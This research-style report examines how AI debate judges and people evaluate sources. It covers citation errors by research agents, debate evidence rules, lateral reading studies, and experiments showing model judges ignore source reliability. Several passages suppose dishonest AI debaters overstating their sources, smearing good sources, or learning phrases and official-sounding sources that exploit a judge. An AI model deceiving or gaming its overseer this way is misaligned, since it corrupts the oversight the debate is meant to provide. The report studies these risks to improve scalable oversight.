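Search tools seem to remove most invented references, though these audits used different models and tasks. The remaining errors are harder for a judge to spot than a dead link, because the link works and the page may well be on the right subject but doesn't support the claim. In the reports that Onweller and colleagues examined, over 80% of the commercial models' citations led to a relevant page. Jeong hypothesizes that a real source that doesn't support the claim may be more dangerous than an invented one, because readers are more inclined to trust it.

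The 23–61% range needs some caution. If a paragraph had one citation at the end, the program applied it to every preceding sentence without its own citation, then failed any sentence with a fact that the cited page contradicted or didn't contain. Some failures are therefore loosely placed citations rather than false claims about a source. In a debate, a loosely placed link would leave the judge unsure which sentence it is meant to support.

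Jeong's figure also depends on a model's judgment. With a judge from a different model family, the share of cited papers that did not support the claim fell from 15.9% to 10.6%. Jeong has not yet compared either judge with human experts. Both figures are higher than the 8.0% rate of major errors in medical journals, but the methods differ too much to show that the agents are worse than human authors.

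In the one experiment that varied how much models searched, more searching led to less accurate citations. Onweller and colleagues limited two models to between 2 and 150 searches and page visits. As the limit rose, the share of GPT-5.4's claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues think the models lose track of which fact came from which page. If so, a debater that reads a hundred pages before a debate should reopen each page before quoting it.

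Models can also misdescribe real sources. Topaz and colleagues checked the author lists of 7,478 references to real papers and found only 51.7% correct. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the rest were invented. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often, but Opus's author lists were right 78.7% of the time and Sonnet's 28.7%. The simple remedy is to copy the details from the database record instead of having the model write them.

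Rao and colleagues excluded invented quotations, and the other audits don't report them separately, so there is no good figure for how often a research agent quotes words that don't appear on the cited page. The audited models also had no side to defend. A debater assigned the wrong answer has a reason to overstate what its sources say, so it could make unsupported claims more often, unless an opponent who checks the citations deters it. But newer models are now available and may make fewer mistakes.

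### How school debate punishes distorted evidence

American school debaters also read out quotations to a judge who hasn't seen the source. The National Speech & Debate Association, which sets rules for these competitions, requires them to produce the original on request. They can bring the quoted page of a printed source and the pages before and after it, or show the live page or a copy of a website. At the association's 2026 National Tournament, debaters may use generative AI to find sources but should not cite it as one.

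The rules define several offences:

- **Distortion** is adding or deleting words so that the author's conclusion changes significantly, for example by removing "not". Adding words without brackets also counts.
- **Non-existent evidence** covers a source that the debater can't or won't produce, and one that doesn't contain the cited material.
- **Clipping** is claiming to have read out a whole marked passage while skipping parts of it.
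- **A straw argument** is presenting a view as the author's own when the author raised it only to refute it.

The association also bans ellipses inside a quotation unless the original has them. Debaters may skip words when they speak, but the written copy must show the skipped words and mark which parts were spoken. Anyone who asks for the copy can then see if a qualifier was dropped. Paraphrases must meet the same standard of accuracy as quotations.

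A debater who uses an ellipsis, a straw argument or clipping loses the round. Distorting evidence or using non-existent evidence also leads to disqualification from the tournament, although officials may relent if the debater produces a missing source within 20 minutes of the end of the round.

During a round, a debater can formally accuse the other side of distorting evidence, citing non-existent evidence or clipping. The judge then stops the debate and examines the evidence. If the accusation is right, the accused side loses; otherwise, the accuser does. Debaters can still criticise a source without making a formal accusation, which avoids this risk.

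A program could apply some of these rules, since it can spot an ellipsis, a word missing from a copied passage, or a source that doesn't contain the quotation. But deciding whether a missing word changes the author's conclusion requires knowing the conclusion, which may be several pages away. Recognising a straw argument also requires reading enough to tell the author's view from the views under discussion. This may be why the rules don't allow a formal accusation of a straw argument in the middle of a round.

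Several of the mask examples would break no rule. Distortion requires added or deleted words, so it doesn't cover a debater who copies one complete sentence and stops before the sentence that undercuts it, or one who uses a trial of hospital staff as evidence about shoppers. An opponent who formally accused either debater of distortion could lose the round, and would do better to read out the missing text and argue the point. The rules also accept published debate handbooks and shared online evidence files as "original" sources, so a debater may never have opened the study being cited.

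Penalising false accusations could be useful in AI debate too. Michael and colleagues saw judges choose the wrong answer because the dishonest debater had convinced them that the honest one was lying. Debaters would have less reason to make such an accusation if they lost whenever it failed. But an honest debater might then keep quiet about a real distortion if it doubted that the judge would recognise it. Judges are most likely to get subtle cases wrong, because those take the most reading to confirm.

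## How people judge an unfamiliar website

A quotation can be genuine, complete and correctly credited and still come from an untrustworthy website. Most studies of how people judge unfamiliar websites come from research on education and misinformation, where no debater argues for or against the page. In these studies, well-educated people often judge a website by how it looks, while professional fact-checkers use a different method.

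In the best-known study, *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched just 45 people evaluate live websites: ten historians with doctorates and teaching posts, ten professional fact-checkers, and 25 first-year undergraduates at Stanford University. They included historians because historians routinely ask who wrote a document and in what circumstances. Participants worked on a laptop and said aloud what they were thinking. Before each task, the researchers reminded them that they could leave a page whenever they liked.

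### Three tests on the live web

In the first test, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two organisations of children's doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the largest professional body in the field, with 64,000 members and 450 paid staff. The American College of Pediatricians has between 200 and 500 members and one full-time employee. Its founders broke away from the Academy in 2002 in a dispute over adoption by same-sex couples. In its article, the College advised schools not to build anti-bullying programmes around particular groups of students, although several studies show that gay, lesbian and transgender students are bullied more than others.

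One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the College by name. On Wikipedia he read about the 2002 split and found links to newspaper reports. He returned to the article 80 seconds into the task, stopped at the phrase "no group should be singled out" and recognised it as a reference to programmes for gay students and students of colour. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

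The second test used minimumwage.com, where an article on Denmark warned that higher wages would raise food prices and reduce jobs. According to its "About" page, the site is a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a non-profit that sponsors nonpartisan research. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the Institute, and neither website mentions the firm. Participants had five minutes to evaluate the site. Those who had not reached the Institute's website by then got a hint that someone else was paying for minimumwage.com and three more minutes to find out who.

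The third test began with a printed news story about nine school students who had sued California over its rules on teachers' job security. Participants had five minutes to find out who paid the legal bill of over a million dollars. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which doctors' site is more reliable? | All 10 chose the Academy | 5 of 10 would not choose | 15 of 25 chose the College, 5 the Academy |
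| Average score for assessing the College (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving the College's first page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds (2 never left) | 100 seconds (9 never left) |
| Found the firm behind the wage site | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time taken by those who found it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Average score for finding who paid the legal bill (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
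| Average time to find the name | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

The students found Welch's name fastest, but the top score also required confirming it and using at least one well-established source. One student found the name in 34 seconds on a website a teachers' union had created about the case, and accepted it without comment. A fact-checker took 50 seconds because she first read the search results, skipped either side's sites, and opened news reports and Wikipedia. Both had the right name, so a low score on this test doesn't always mean a wrong answer, but the student would not have noticed if the union's site had been wrong.

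### How lateral reading works

Wineburg and McGrew call the fact-checkers' method lateral reading, because they opened new browser tabs alongside the first one. Most of the historians and students read vertically, moving up and down the page, or around the same website, in search of signs that it was trustworthy. The fact-checkers' procedure went roughly like this:

1. Before reading the page closely, find out who publishes it. The "About" page is useful for the publisher's name, but not as evidence of its honesty.
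2. Open a new tab and search for that name in quotation marks, adding a word such as "funding" if the first results don't help.
3. Read the list of results before clicking on any of them, and skip the publisher's own pages. Wineburg and McGrew call this click restraint.
4. Open a source with an established reputation, or a Wikipedia entry that links to some, and look for who owns or pays for the site.
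5. Confirm the answer in a second source.
6. Go back to the original page and read it with that knowledge.

On the wage site, one fact-checker looked at the article for six seconds before opening the "About" page and then the Institute's own website. She called the Institute's description of itself "profoundly not helpful" and searched for its name. She skipped the first four results and opened a SourceWatch entry that listed the Institute among several front groups of a public relations firm. The entry cited a public radio story in which a New York Times reporter described visiting the address and seeing no sign of the Institute. She searched the story for the Institute's name to confirm this. This took a little over two minutes, and she had barely read the article.

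Lateral reading takes some skill. One historian tried to investigate minimumwage.com but typed the name with a space and without quotation marks. The search returned a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating, so she gave up and went back to the site. The fact-checkers also knew a good deal about which publications to trust and which lean left or right, and nobody can learn that in the middle of a task.

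### Why reading the page itself fails

The College's name, logo, ".org" address, tidy layout and lack of advertisements impressed historians and students. One student thought the ".org" might mean that a government agency had subsidised the site. Others trusted the article because it had an abstract and headings like a scientific paper, or because it gave more information about bullying than the Academy's page did. The article's bland tone also made it more credible, since nothing in it seemed extreme.

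Seven of the ten historians commented on the references at the end, and several said that the names of academic journals made them trust the site more. Six of the ten references were to refereed journals. The others included two Yahoo News blogs and an online dictionary.

Wineburg and McGrew compare this to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is to belong to a category by how much it resembles a typical member. The College's page resembled a medical authority's page, so readers took it for one. But an advocacy group can easily copy all of these features, so they are poor evidence of reliability.

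Vertical readers misjudged the two websites for different reasons. The College's mission statement openly endorses the family of a married father and mother, and in Stanford University's *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility*, Wineburg said it was "extremely easy to see" what the group stood for. A careful reader could have found this without leaving the site, but most participants were looking at other things. The decisive fact was missing from minimumwage.com, so even a perfect reader would have had to look elsewhere.

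Two of the study's groups had only ten people each, so a few different recruits could have changed the averages noticeably, and two of the historians worked much like the fact-checkers. Wineburg and McGrew also picked two websites that had something damaging to find. The results therefore provide little evidence of how lateral readers would treat a careful laboratory that nobody has written about, and they might well have rejected it.

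### Whether people can learn it

Researchers have taught lateral reading to students in several trials, usually with good results on tests soon afterwards. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 students who had the lessons as part of a civics course with 94 who took the ordinary course from the same instructors. The lessons took six class sessions, with three homework assignments. Before and after the lessons, students judged four pieces of online content, such as a photograph or a news article, and explained their reasoning. A top score required leaving the page and reaching the right conclusion.

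Before the lessons, only 7% of all the students did this on at least one of the four problems. Afterwards, the taught students averaged about one top score, while the comparison group averaged 0.03. After adjusting for differences between students and instructors, Brodsky and colleagues estimated that the lessons multiplied the odds of a top score by 36. This estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 7 to 185) because almost nobody in the comparison group succeeded. Of the taught students, 39% still got no top scores.

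The lessons helped least with claims from an organisation with an interest in the subject, such as a video about coal technology from the National Mining Association. This is the kind of problem that looks most like a debate citation. Only 14.2% of the taught students got the top score on it, compared with 43.7% on fake news stories.

Before the lessons, students also said they did this kind of checking somewhere between "sometimes" and "often", but hardly any of them did it on the test. Experimenters who want to know whether debate judges check sources should therefore record what the judges do instead of asking them.

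Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral reading*, added four one-hour lessons to an online nutrition course. The average score of the 87 students rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. The study had no control group, but the students' behavior changed greatly. In one task, they judged whether a website that disputes the scientific consensus on climate change was a trustworthy source on global warming. Three students left the site to look for information about it before the lessons, and 67 did afterwards. The number who treated a ".org" address as a sign of legitimacy fell from 23 to seven, and the number who trusted the site because it contained links or citations fell from 21 to seven.

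Of the 67 students who left the site, however, only 36 raised sound doubts about it. The other 31 judged it credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason, although a search would have turned up several sources on its funding from fossil fuel companies. It is apparently easier to get people to open a new tab than to get them to find the relevant information and draw the right conclusion from it.

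*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, which assigned the lessons to whole classes at random, found that students in a city school district also improved. *Judging a text by its author* (Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled experiments on four ways of teaching people to assess sources. On average, teaching raised scores by a modest 0.42 standard deviations, and lateral reading had the largest effects of the four. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small harmful effect (−0.33) to a very large benefit (1.17).

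It is less clear that the gains last. Brodsky and colleagues tested their students about two weeks after the last lesson and call for research on whether the improvement persists. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) describes a study of 459 Swedish upper secondary students in which short lessons on disinformation had no long-term effect on students' ability to tell credible news from misleading news. The Swedish lessons may have differed from the American ones, but the finding is a reason not to assume that one training session would prepare a debate judge for months of work.

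### When searching makes people believe false articles

Lateral reading depends on what a search turns up, and a careless search can mislead. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, most of them only two or three days old. The most common rating among professional fact-checkers determined whether an article counted as true or as false/misleading. Experiments 1 and 5 compared people who were encouraged or told to search online with people who weren't. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching.

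| Experiment | Articles | Change in false articles rated true | Change in true articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 48 hours old | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2 | Up to 48 hours old | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | The same articles, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | About COVID-19, up to 72 hours old | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Up to 72 hours old, with a record of searches | +10.7 | +15 |

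In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to "false".

Aslett and colleagues explain this by data voids, topics on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Few reputable outlets cover a made-up story, while less scrupulous ones copy it from each other, so someone who searches for it finds several websites that seem to agree.

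The fifth experiment tested this explanation with a browser extension that recorded each person's searches and the first ten results from Google. Among people checking false articles, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those checking true ones. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For a false article that warned of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches containing both words returned an unreliable site, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned none.

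Searching online raised belief in false articles among people whose results included a fair number of unreliable sites, but had no detectable effect among those who saw only very reliable ones. This fits the explanation that unreliable results raised belief, but doesn't prove it, because the groups differed in other ways too. People chose their own search terms, and those who knew less about the internet were more likely to paste in the headline.

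In the first and fifth experiments, which compared separate groups, belief in true articles rose slightly more than belief in false ones, so the results also don't show that searching always makes people worse at telling true from false. Searching seems to have made people more willing to call any article true. The increase was particularly large for true articles from low-quality sources, at 23 points in the fifth experiment, compared with 9 points for true articles from mainstream outlets. Searching can therefore increase belief in true claims from unimpressive websites as well as in false claims.

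There is also some doubt about which articles were false, because the fact-checkers often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles that would still have been rated false if one fact-checker had changed their mind, the effect pointed the same way but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments they reanalysed.

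A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the opposite effect. After 104 people searched the internet, their average credibility rating for misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The topic alone can't explain the disagreement, because the fourth experiment by Aslett and colleagues was also about COVID-19. Their articles were only days old, which may matter because there was little time for anyone to publish a correction, but the effect they found persisted when they tested other articles months later.

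Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, presented the result as a challenge to the usual advice to open new tabs and look for confirmation. But looking for confirmation of a story is different from investigating its publisher. Searching for "engineered famine" shows who else uses the phrase, while searching for the website's name may reveal that it has a record of inventing stories. Aslett and colleagues gave people only limited guidance on how to search, and they describe teaching lateral reading as a promising step that needs more testing. Aslett recommends it in *Doing Your Own Online Fact-checking May Not Be as Effective*, a summary from his university, UCF. The two sets of results are compatible if the benefit comes from looking up the source, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of search on the same articles.

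### How people question answers from language models

People increasingly learn about sources from an AI system's descriptions, much as a debate judge does. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of real chatbot conversations, which run up to 2025. In about three-quarters of them, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted these replies by whether the user accepted the answer, checked it (for example, by asking for a source), or challenged it with an objection or correction.

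Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers and showed no doubt about the rest. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, they questioned at least 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing.

The answers often gave users little to inspect. In 31.9% of them, the chatbot referred to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The program that detected references to authority was right about two-thirds of the time in a small check, which would lower the first figure to about 21%. The second figure is probably too low, because the collections didn't preserve every link. For Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, 39.8% of the answers that seemed to cite something had no source left in the record. Even with a generous allowance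 for the program's errors, mentions of an authority outnumbered web addresses by at least ten to one.

These records don't show whether users clicked on links or looked things up elsewhere, so some people who seemed to accept an answer may have checked it carefully. Biswas and Lin could see only the checking that users did by questioning the same chatbot. Asking "Are you sure?" gives the chatbot a chance to correct itself, but it isn't lateral reading, because the user doesn't consult an independent source. The records also don't show whether the users who objected were right.

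### What this suggests for a debate judge

None of these studies involved an AI debate, so what follows is inference from how people behave in other settings.

Judges who can't see the cited page, like those in the COVID-19 debates that Rahman and colleagues ran, can't be misled by its logo or layout. But they can still be misled by the source's name, as people were in the bullying test. "American College of Pediatricians" sounds at least as official as "American Academy of Pediatrics", and a debater would naturally introduce either as a leading body of doctors. These judges also miss information on the page that would help them, such as a mission statement that reveals what a group campaigns for.

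Giving the judge the page but no search engine would help with a site like the College's, if the judge reads the right parts, but not with one like minimumwage.com, where the important fact is not on the page. In the second case, the judge has to rely on prior knowledge or on the opponent. An opponent with web access can do the lateral reading and report, for example, that the invented Free Breathing Institute belongs to a mask manufacturer. To be convincing, the opponent should quote a source the judge already trusts. A dishonest opponent could use the same tactic to smear a good source, so the first debater needs a chance to reply.

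Even the fact-checkers needed almost three and a half minutes on average to find out who was behind the wage site. At that rate, checking a debate with 12 citations would take about 41 minutes, and an untrained judge would take longer and miss more. A judge with only a few minutes per case would do better to investigate the one or two sources that the verdict depends on than to glance at all of them.

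Giving judges a search engine could also backfire. A judge who pastes a debater's sentence into it is doing what the people with the worst results did in the fifth experiment by Aslett and colleagues. The debater also chose those words and has a stake in the outcome. A debater that learns from winning might come to favour distinctive phrases like "engineered famine", because judges who search for them find pages that agree with it. Searching for the publisher's name and describing the claim in neutral words should reduce this risk.

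The debater has also chosen the page. Wineburg and McGrew gave their participants particular websites, whereas a debater can look through hundreds and cite the one most likely to impress the judge. A professional appearance is then even weaker evidence of credibility than it would be on a page found by chance. Finding no criticism of the publisher in a search may not mean much either, because a debater can pick one so obscure that nobody has criticised it.

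When a judge discovers that a source is untrustworthy, the claim loses the support of that citation but may still be true. The student who relied on the teachers' union website, for example, correctly named the man who paid the legal bill. A debater who cites a bad source may likewise be defending the right answer.

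## What model judges know about a source and what they act on

The fact-checkers Wineburg and McGrew watched investigated a website and then used what they found. Language models often fail at the second step. In several experiments, models correctly identified the more reliable of two sources but then gave an answer that took little or no account of that reliability. Asking a model judge which source is more reliable is therefore a poor way to predict its verdict.

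These experiments come from research on how models rate news sites and handle conflicting sources. None of them is a debate.

### How models rate real news sites

Researchers usually compare models' ratings of real websites with ratings from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. NewsGuard's journalists give each news site a reliability score from 0 to 100 (*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, 2025). Media Bias/Fact Check rates more than 9,200 sources for factual reporting and political slant.

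In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B) the home page text of 2,302 news sites. They asked the models whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable" or giving examples.

The models were better at identifying unreliable sites than reliable ones. They agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites, but GPT-4o mini also rated 33% of the reliable ones unreliable. Among the 977 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated, the models agreed with it on over 90% of those with high or low credibility. They differed from one another on the middle group, where GPT-4o mini rated 75% of sites unreliable, Llama 66%, and Gemini about half.

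Loru and colleagues also took equal samples from each of NewsGuard's political categories and found that all three models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites much more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. If a debate judge did the same, a debater could lose for citing a reliable right-leaning newspaper, and training on that judge's verdicts would teach debaters to avoid such newspapers.

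It isn't clear that politics itself caused the errors. When the models listed the words on each home page that had decided their rating, "trump", "biden" and "deep state" were among the most common for unreliable sites, and "local news" was common for reliable ones. The models may have been reacting to heated language, which some reliable right-leaning sites might use more. Their lists are also weak evidence, because a model's explanation of its answer may not match what produced it. Either way, rating a site from its home page is vertical reading, which has the weaknesses that Wineburg and McGrew found when people did it.

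Models don't rate every site they are asked about. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they could rate most of the news outlets on its list. *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam) had nine models rate the country's 20 most popular outlets. The larger models often declined because they had too little information, while the smaller ones were more likely to make things up. Declining is safer for a debate judge than inventing a reputation for a source it doesn't know.

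Another approach is to ask a model more specific questions. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025) turns the criteria that professional fact-checkers use into prompts and combines the model's answers into a rating of the whole outlet.

These findings cover only outlets prominent enough to have been rated. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) checked the websites in a large set of search results against Media Bias/Fact Check's list. The list covered only 20.8% of the ordinary results and 18.7% of the sources cited in AI-written overviews. Most pages a debater might cite therefore have no expert rating to compare with the model's.

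A model can also agree with reliable publishers without seeing any source. Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked three sizes of Google's PaLM-2 whether claims that journalists had fact-checked were true. The smallest model scored 0.51 and the largest 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement with the journalists. A judge may therefore reach the verdict that good sources support because it learned the answer in training. To find out whether the source itself has any effect, researchers have to ask about facts the model can't have learned in training.

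### Swapping two sources' track records

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, did this with 500 invented scenarios and 13 models. In one scenario, the question is which cabinet holds a reference binder at two in the afternoon, and two observers support different answers. The text also gives each observer's record in eight earlier cases where a trusted check later settled the facts. One observer was right in seven and the other in four.

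Zhang and colleagues asked about each scenario in separate requests, so that no answer could influence another. In one request they asked which observer had the better record, and in another they asked which cabinet the evidence supported. They then swapped the two records, left everything else unchanged, and asked again.

Call the two possible answers A and B. In the arrangement HL, the source supporting A has the high record and the source supporting B has the low one. In LH, the records are the other way round. The effect of the swap is

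Δ = Pr(model chooses B | LH) − Pr(model chooses B | HL).

If a model chooses B in 80% of scenarios when B's source has the better record and in 30% when A's source has it, the effect is 50 percentage points. A model that always follows the better record scores 100, and one whose choices never change scores 0.

The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The results for all 500 are similar. The last column shows how much the models' choices changed when two matching reports came from separate observations instead of a shared one.

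| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of separate observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 20.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 42.3 |

All six models could almost always identify the source with the better record, but they ranged from ignoring this completely to following it every time. Failing to notice the records can't explain the low scores. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better source both before and after the swap, the effect was still 0.7 points.

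Ignoring the records looks like a mistake. Suppose that exactly one source is right and that past accuracy is a fair guide. The odds that the source with the better record is the right one are then (7/8 × 4/8) to (1/8 × 4/8), or seven to one, so a judge trying to be right as often as possible would always follow it.

Zhang and colleagues are more cautious and don't mark either answer as correct. Each scenario also includes a trusted record of how things stood earlier in the day, which might give a model some reason to stick with one answer. The team ran Alibaba's open Qwen models with step-by-step reasoning turned off and the commercial models at their providers' own settings, so part of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol may come from reasoning.

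Some judges were also worse at recognizing how sources compared than the table suggests, because the table covers only sources with different records. When both sources had been right seven times out of eight, GPT-5.4 correctly called them equal in 4.3% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 31.7%, and Grok 4.3 in all of them. A judge that sees a difference between two equally good sources could reject one of them for no reason.

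The differences between models nearly disappeared when the text included a trusted check of the disputed fact. Every model in the table then answered correctly at least 96.8% of the time. An evaluation that used only questions with decisive evidence would therefore miss the problem.

### Independent reports and the order of the text

A model that responds strongly to track records may respond less to other features of the evidence. GPT-6 Sol responded most to the swap, but GPT-5.4, which almost ignored the records, responded most to separate observations. Qwen3.5-27B came second on that measure despite barely reacting to the swap. Testing a judge on track records would reveal little about whether it can tell two independent studies from two articles about the same study.

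To measure this, Zhang and colleagues had two messengers report the same thing, relaying either one shared observation or two separate ones. The number of messages and speakers stayed the same, so only the amount of underlying evidence changed.

Even this measure varies across scenarios for the same model. When Zhang and colleagues varied independence together with the sources' records and the clarity of the evidence, the effect was only 0.7 points for GPT-6 Sol but rose to 55.0 points for Claude Opus 4.7.

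The order of the text affected some models more than the sources did. Qwen3.5-27B's choices changed by 43.7 points depending on which part of the evidence came first, over 60 times the effect of swapping the records. Order had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol (0.2 points). One side's case always comes first in a debate, so a judge like Qwen3.5-27B could give different verdicts on the same citations depending on which side that is.

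### What added instructions changed

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make track records matter more, using three Qwen models and all 500 scenarios. They added text with no new evidence just before the final question. The table shows the effect of swapping the records, in percentage points.

| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
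| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts again, in a paragraph | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The organised facts and a rule for weighing them | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Under the rule, the model should consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the evidence, whether reports are independent, and when the events happened. It should not count repeated reports as separate support or rely on the order of the text. The rule doesn't favour either answer.

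Repeating the records next to the question gave them some influence on the two larger models, and the rule gave them much more. Organising the facts by source made little difference to that influence. The records never influenced the smallest model, but another part of the rule did, raising the effect of separate observations on its choices from 36.2 points to 58.2.

A few sentences can have a large effect, but Zhang and colleagues tested the rule only together with the organised facts, so the rule alone might do less. They also didn't test it on any commercial model, such as GPT-5.4. It is also unclear whether the credibility instruction that Rahman and colleagues gave their model judges changed any verdicts.

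Adding text unrelated to the sources by itself cut the effect of text order on Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 points to 16.0. Anyone testing a new instruction for a judge should therefore compare it with filler of the same length, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### Using a source despite a warning

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) looks at a more obvious failure, in which a model uses material from a source it has been told to ignore. GPT-4o wrote documents for the test in the style of well-known websites, including Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, a fan fiction site and 4chan, an unmoderated forum. The test also includes rambling documents with no named source. The documents describe invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and each is labelled with its supposed origin.

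The test has three tasks:

1. The model gets a factual question and a single untrustworthy document that answers it. It should decline to answer.
2. The model gets a trustworthy and an untrustworthy document with slightly different figures. It should give the trustworthy document's figure.
3. The model summarises a subject using both kinds of document. It should leave out facts that appear only in the untrustworthy one.

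Every task's prompt contained some irrelevant web pages as padding and a warning to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often four models failed. The ranges cover fan fiction, 4chan and the documents with no named source.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer | 99–100% | 37–71% | 96–100% | 99–100% |
| Choosing between two figures | 10–28% | 3–16% | 1–7% | 1–28% |
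| Writing a summary | 20–46% | 5–25% | 24–42% | 41–56% |

Ahdritz and Kleiman report that all the models could identify the better sources when asked separately. The results of the second task support this, since the models usually picked the better source when they had one. But when only a bad source was available, most of them repeated its claims almost every time. This is a reason to prefer debate to consultancy, because an opponent can show the judge a second source. The benefit would disappear if the opponent had no better page to cite, which could easily happen with an obscure question.

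Models that reason step by step generally did better, but reasoning didn't always help. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised information about an invented agency from a Wikipedia-style article and a piece of fan fiction. Its reasoning began with a warning that fan fiction is not a factual source and should be used with caution. Its summary still included the claim that the agency "may administer" a Climate Resilience Grant Program, which existed only in the fan fiction. A judge could similarly dismiss a source early in its written reasoning and then rely on it in the verdict.

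Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, each made up of a Reuters report and an article on the same topic from an unreliable site. They inserted a contradictory detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters version 28.8% of the time, compared with an average of 20.3% on the invented documents. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they tested on only 150 pairs, the rates were 24.0% and 9.3%.

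These rates include cases where the model declined to choose. Gemini answered "I don't know" to 22% of the questions about real articles, often while explaining that Reuters was the more trustworthy source. That may be too cautious, but it is a less serious mistake than believing the unreliable site. A debate judge has to pick a side, so the test doesn't show what Gemini would have done as a judge.

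The tested models are now more than a year old. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that not all newer models share the weakness, since GPT-6 Sol acted on the better record every time. But the SMeL Test requires a model to ignore a document altogether, which may be harder than choosing between two.

### Governments, newspapers and individuals

Web sources rarely come with a record of past accuracy, so a judge may have to rely on the type of source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how source type affects 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

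Each question concerned an invented person, building, event or similar subject. The model saw two tables of facts that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had to say which value was right. Schuster and colleagues made the two values equally plausible and credited each table to an invented source: a government agency, a newspaper, a private individual or a social media user.

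They measured how much the names of the sources changed the model's answer:

SP = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources).

P(A) is the probability the model gives to the value in table A. Suppose P(A) is 50% when the tables have no sources, and 70% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user. The source preference is then 20 percentage points in favour of the agency. Subtracting the no-source probability removes any bias the model already had towards one of the values. Schuster and colleagues averaged this difference over 7,440 pairs of tables, showing each pair in both orders.

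Overall, the models ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Of the 13 models, 11 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's academic title, age or gender had only a weak effect.

The ranking is a reasonable rule of thumb when nothing else is known, but it can mislead. Schuster and colleagues point to a 1951 experiment by Hovland and Weiss, in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The models in this study also saw only names, so an official-sounding name was enough to earn a source extra weight. A debater could exploit this by citing a source like the invented Free Breathing Institute instead of a named researcher who knows more.

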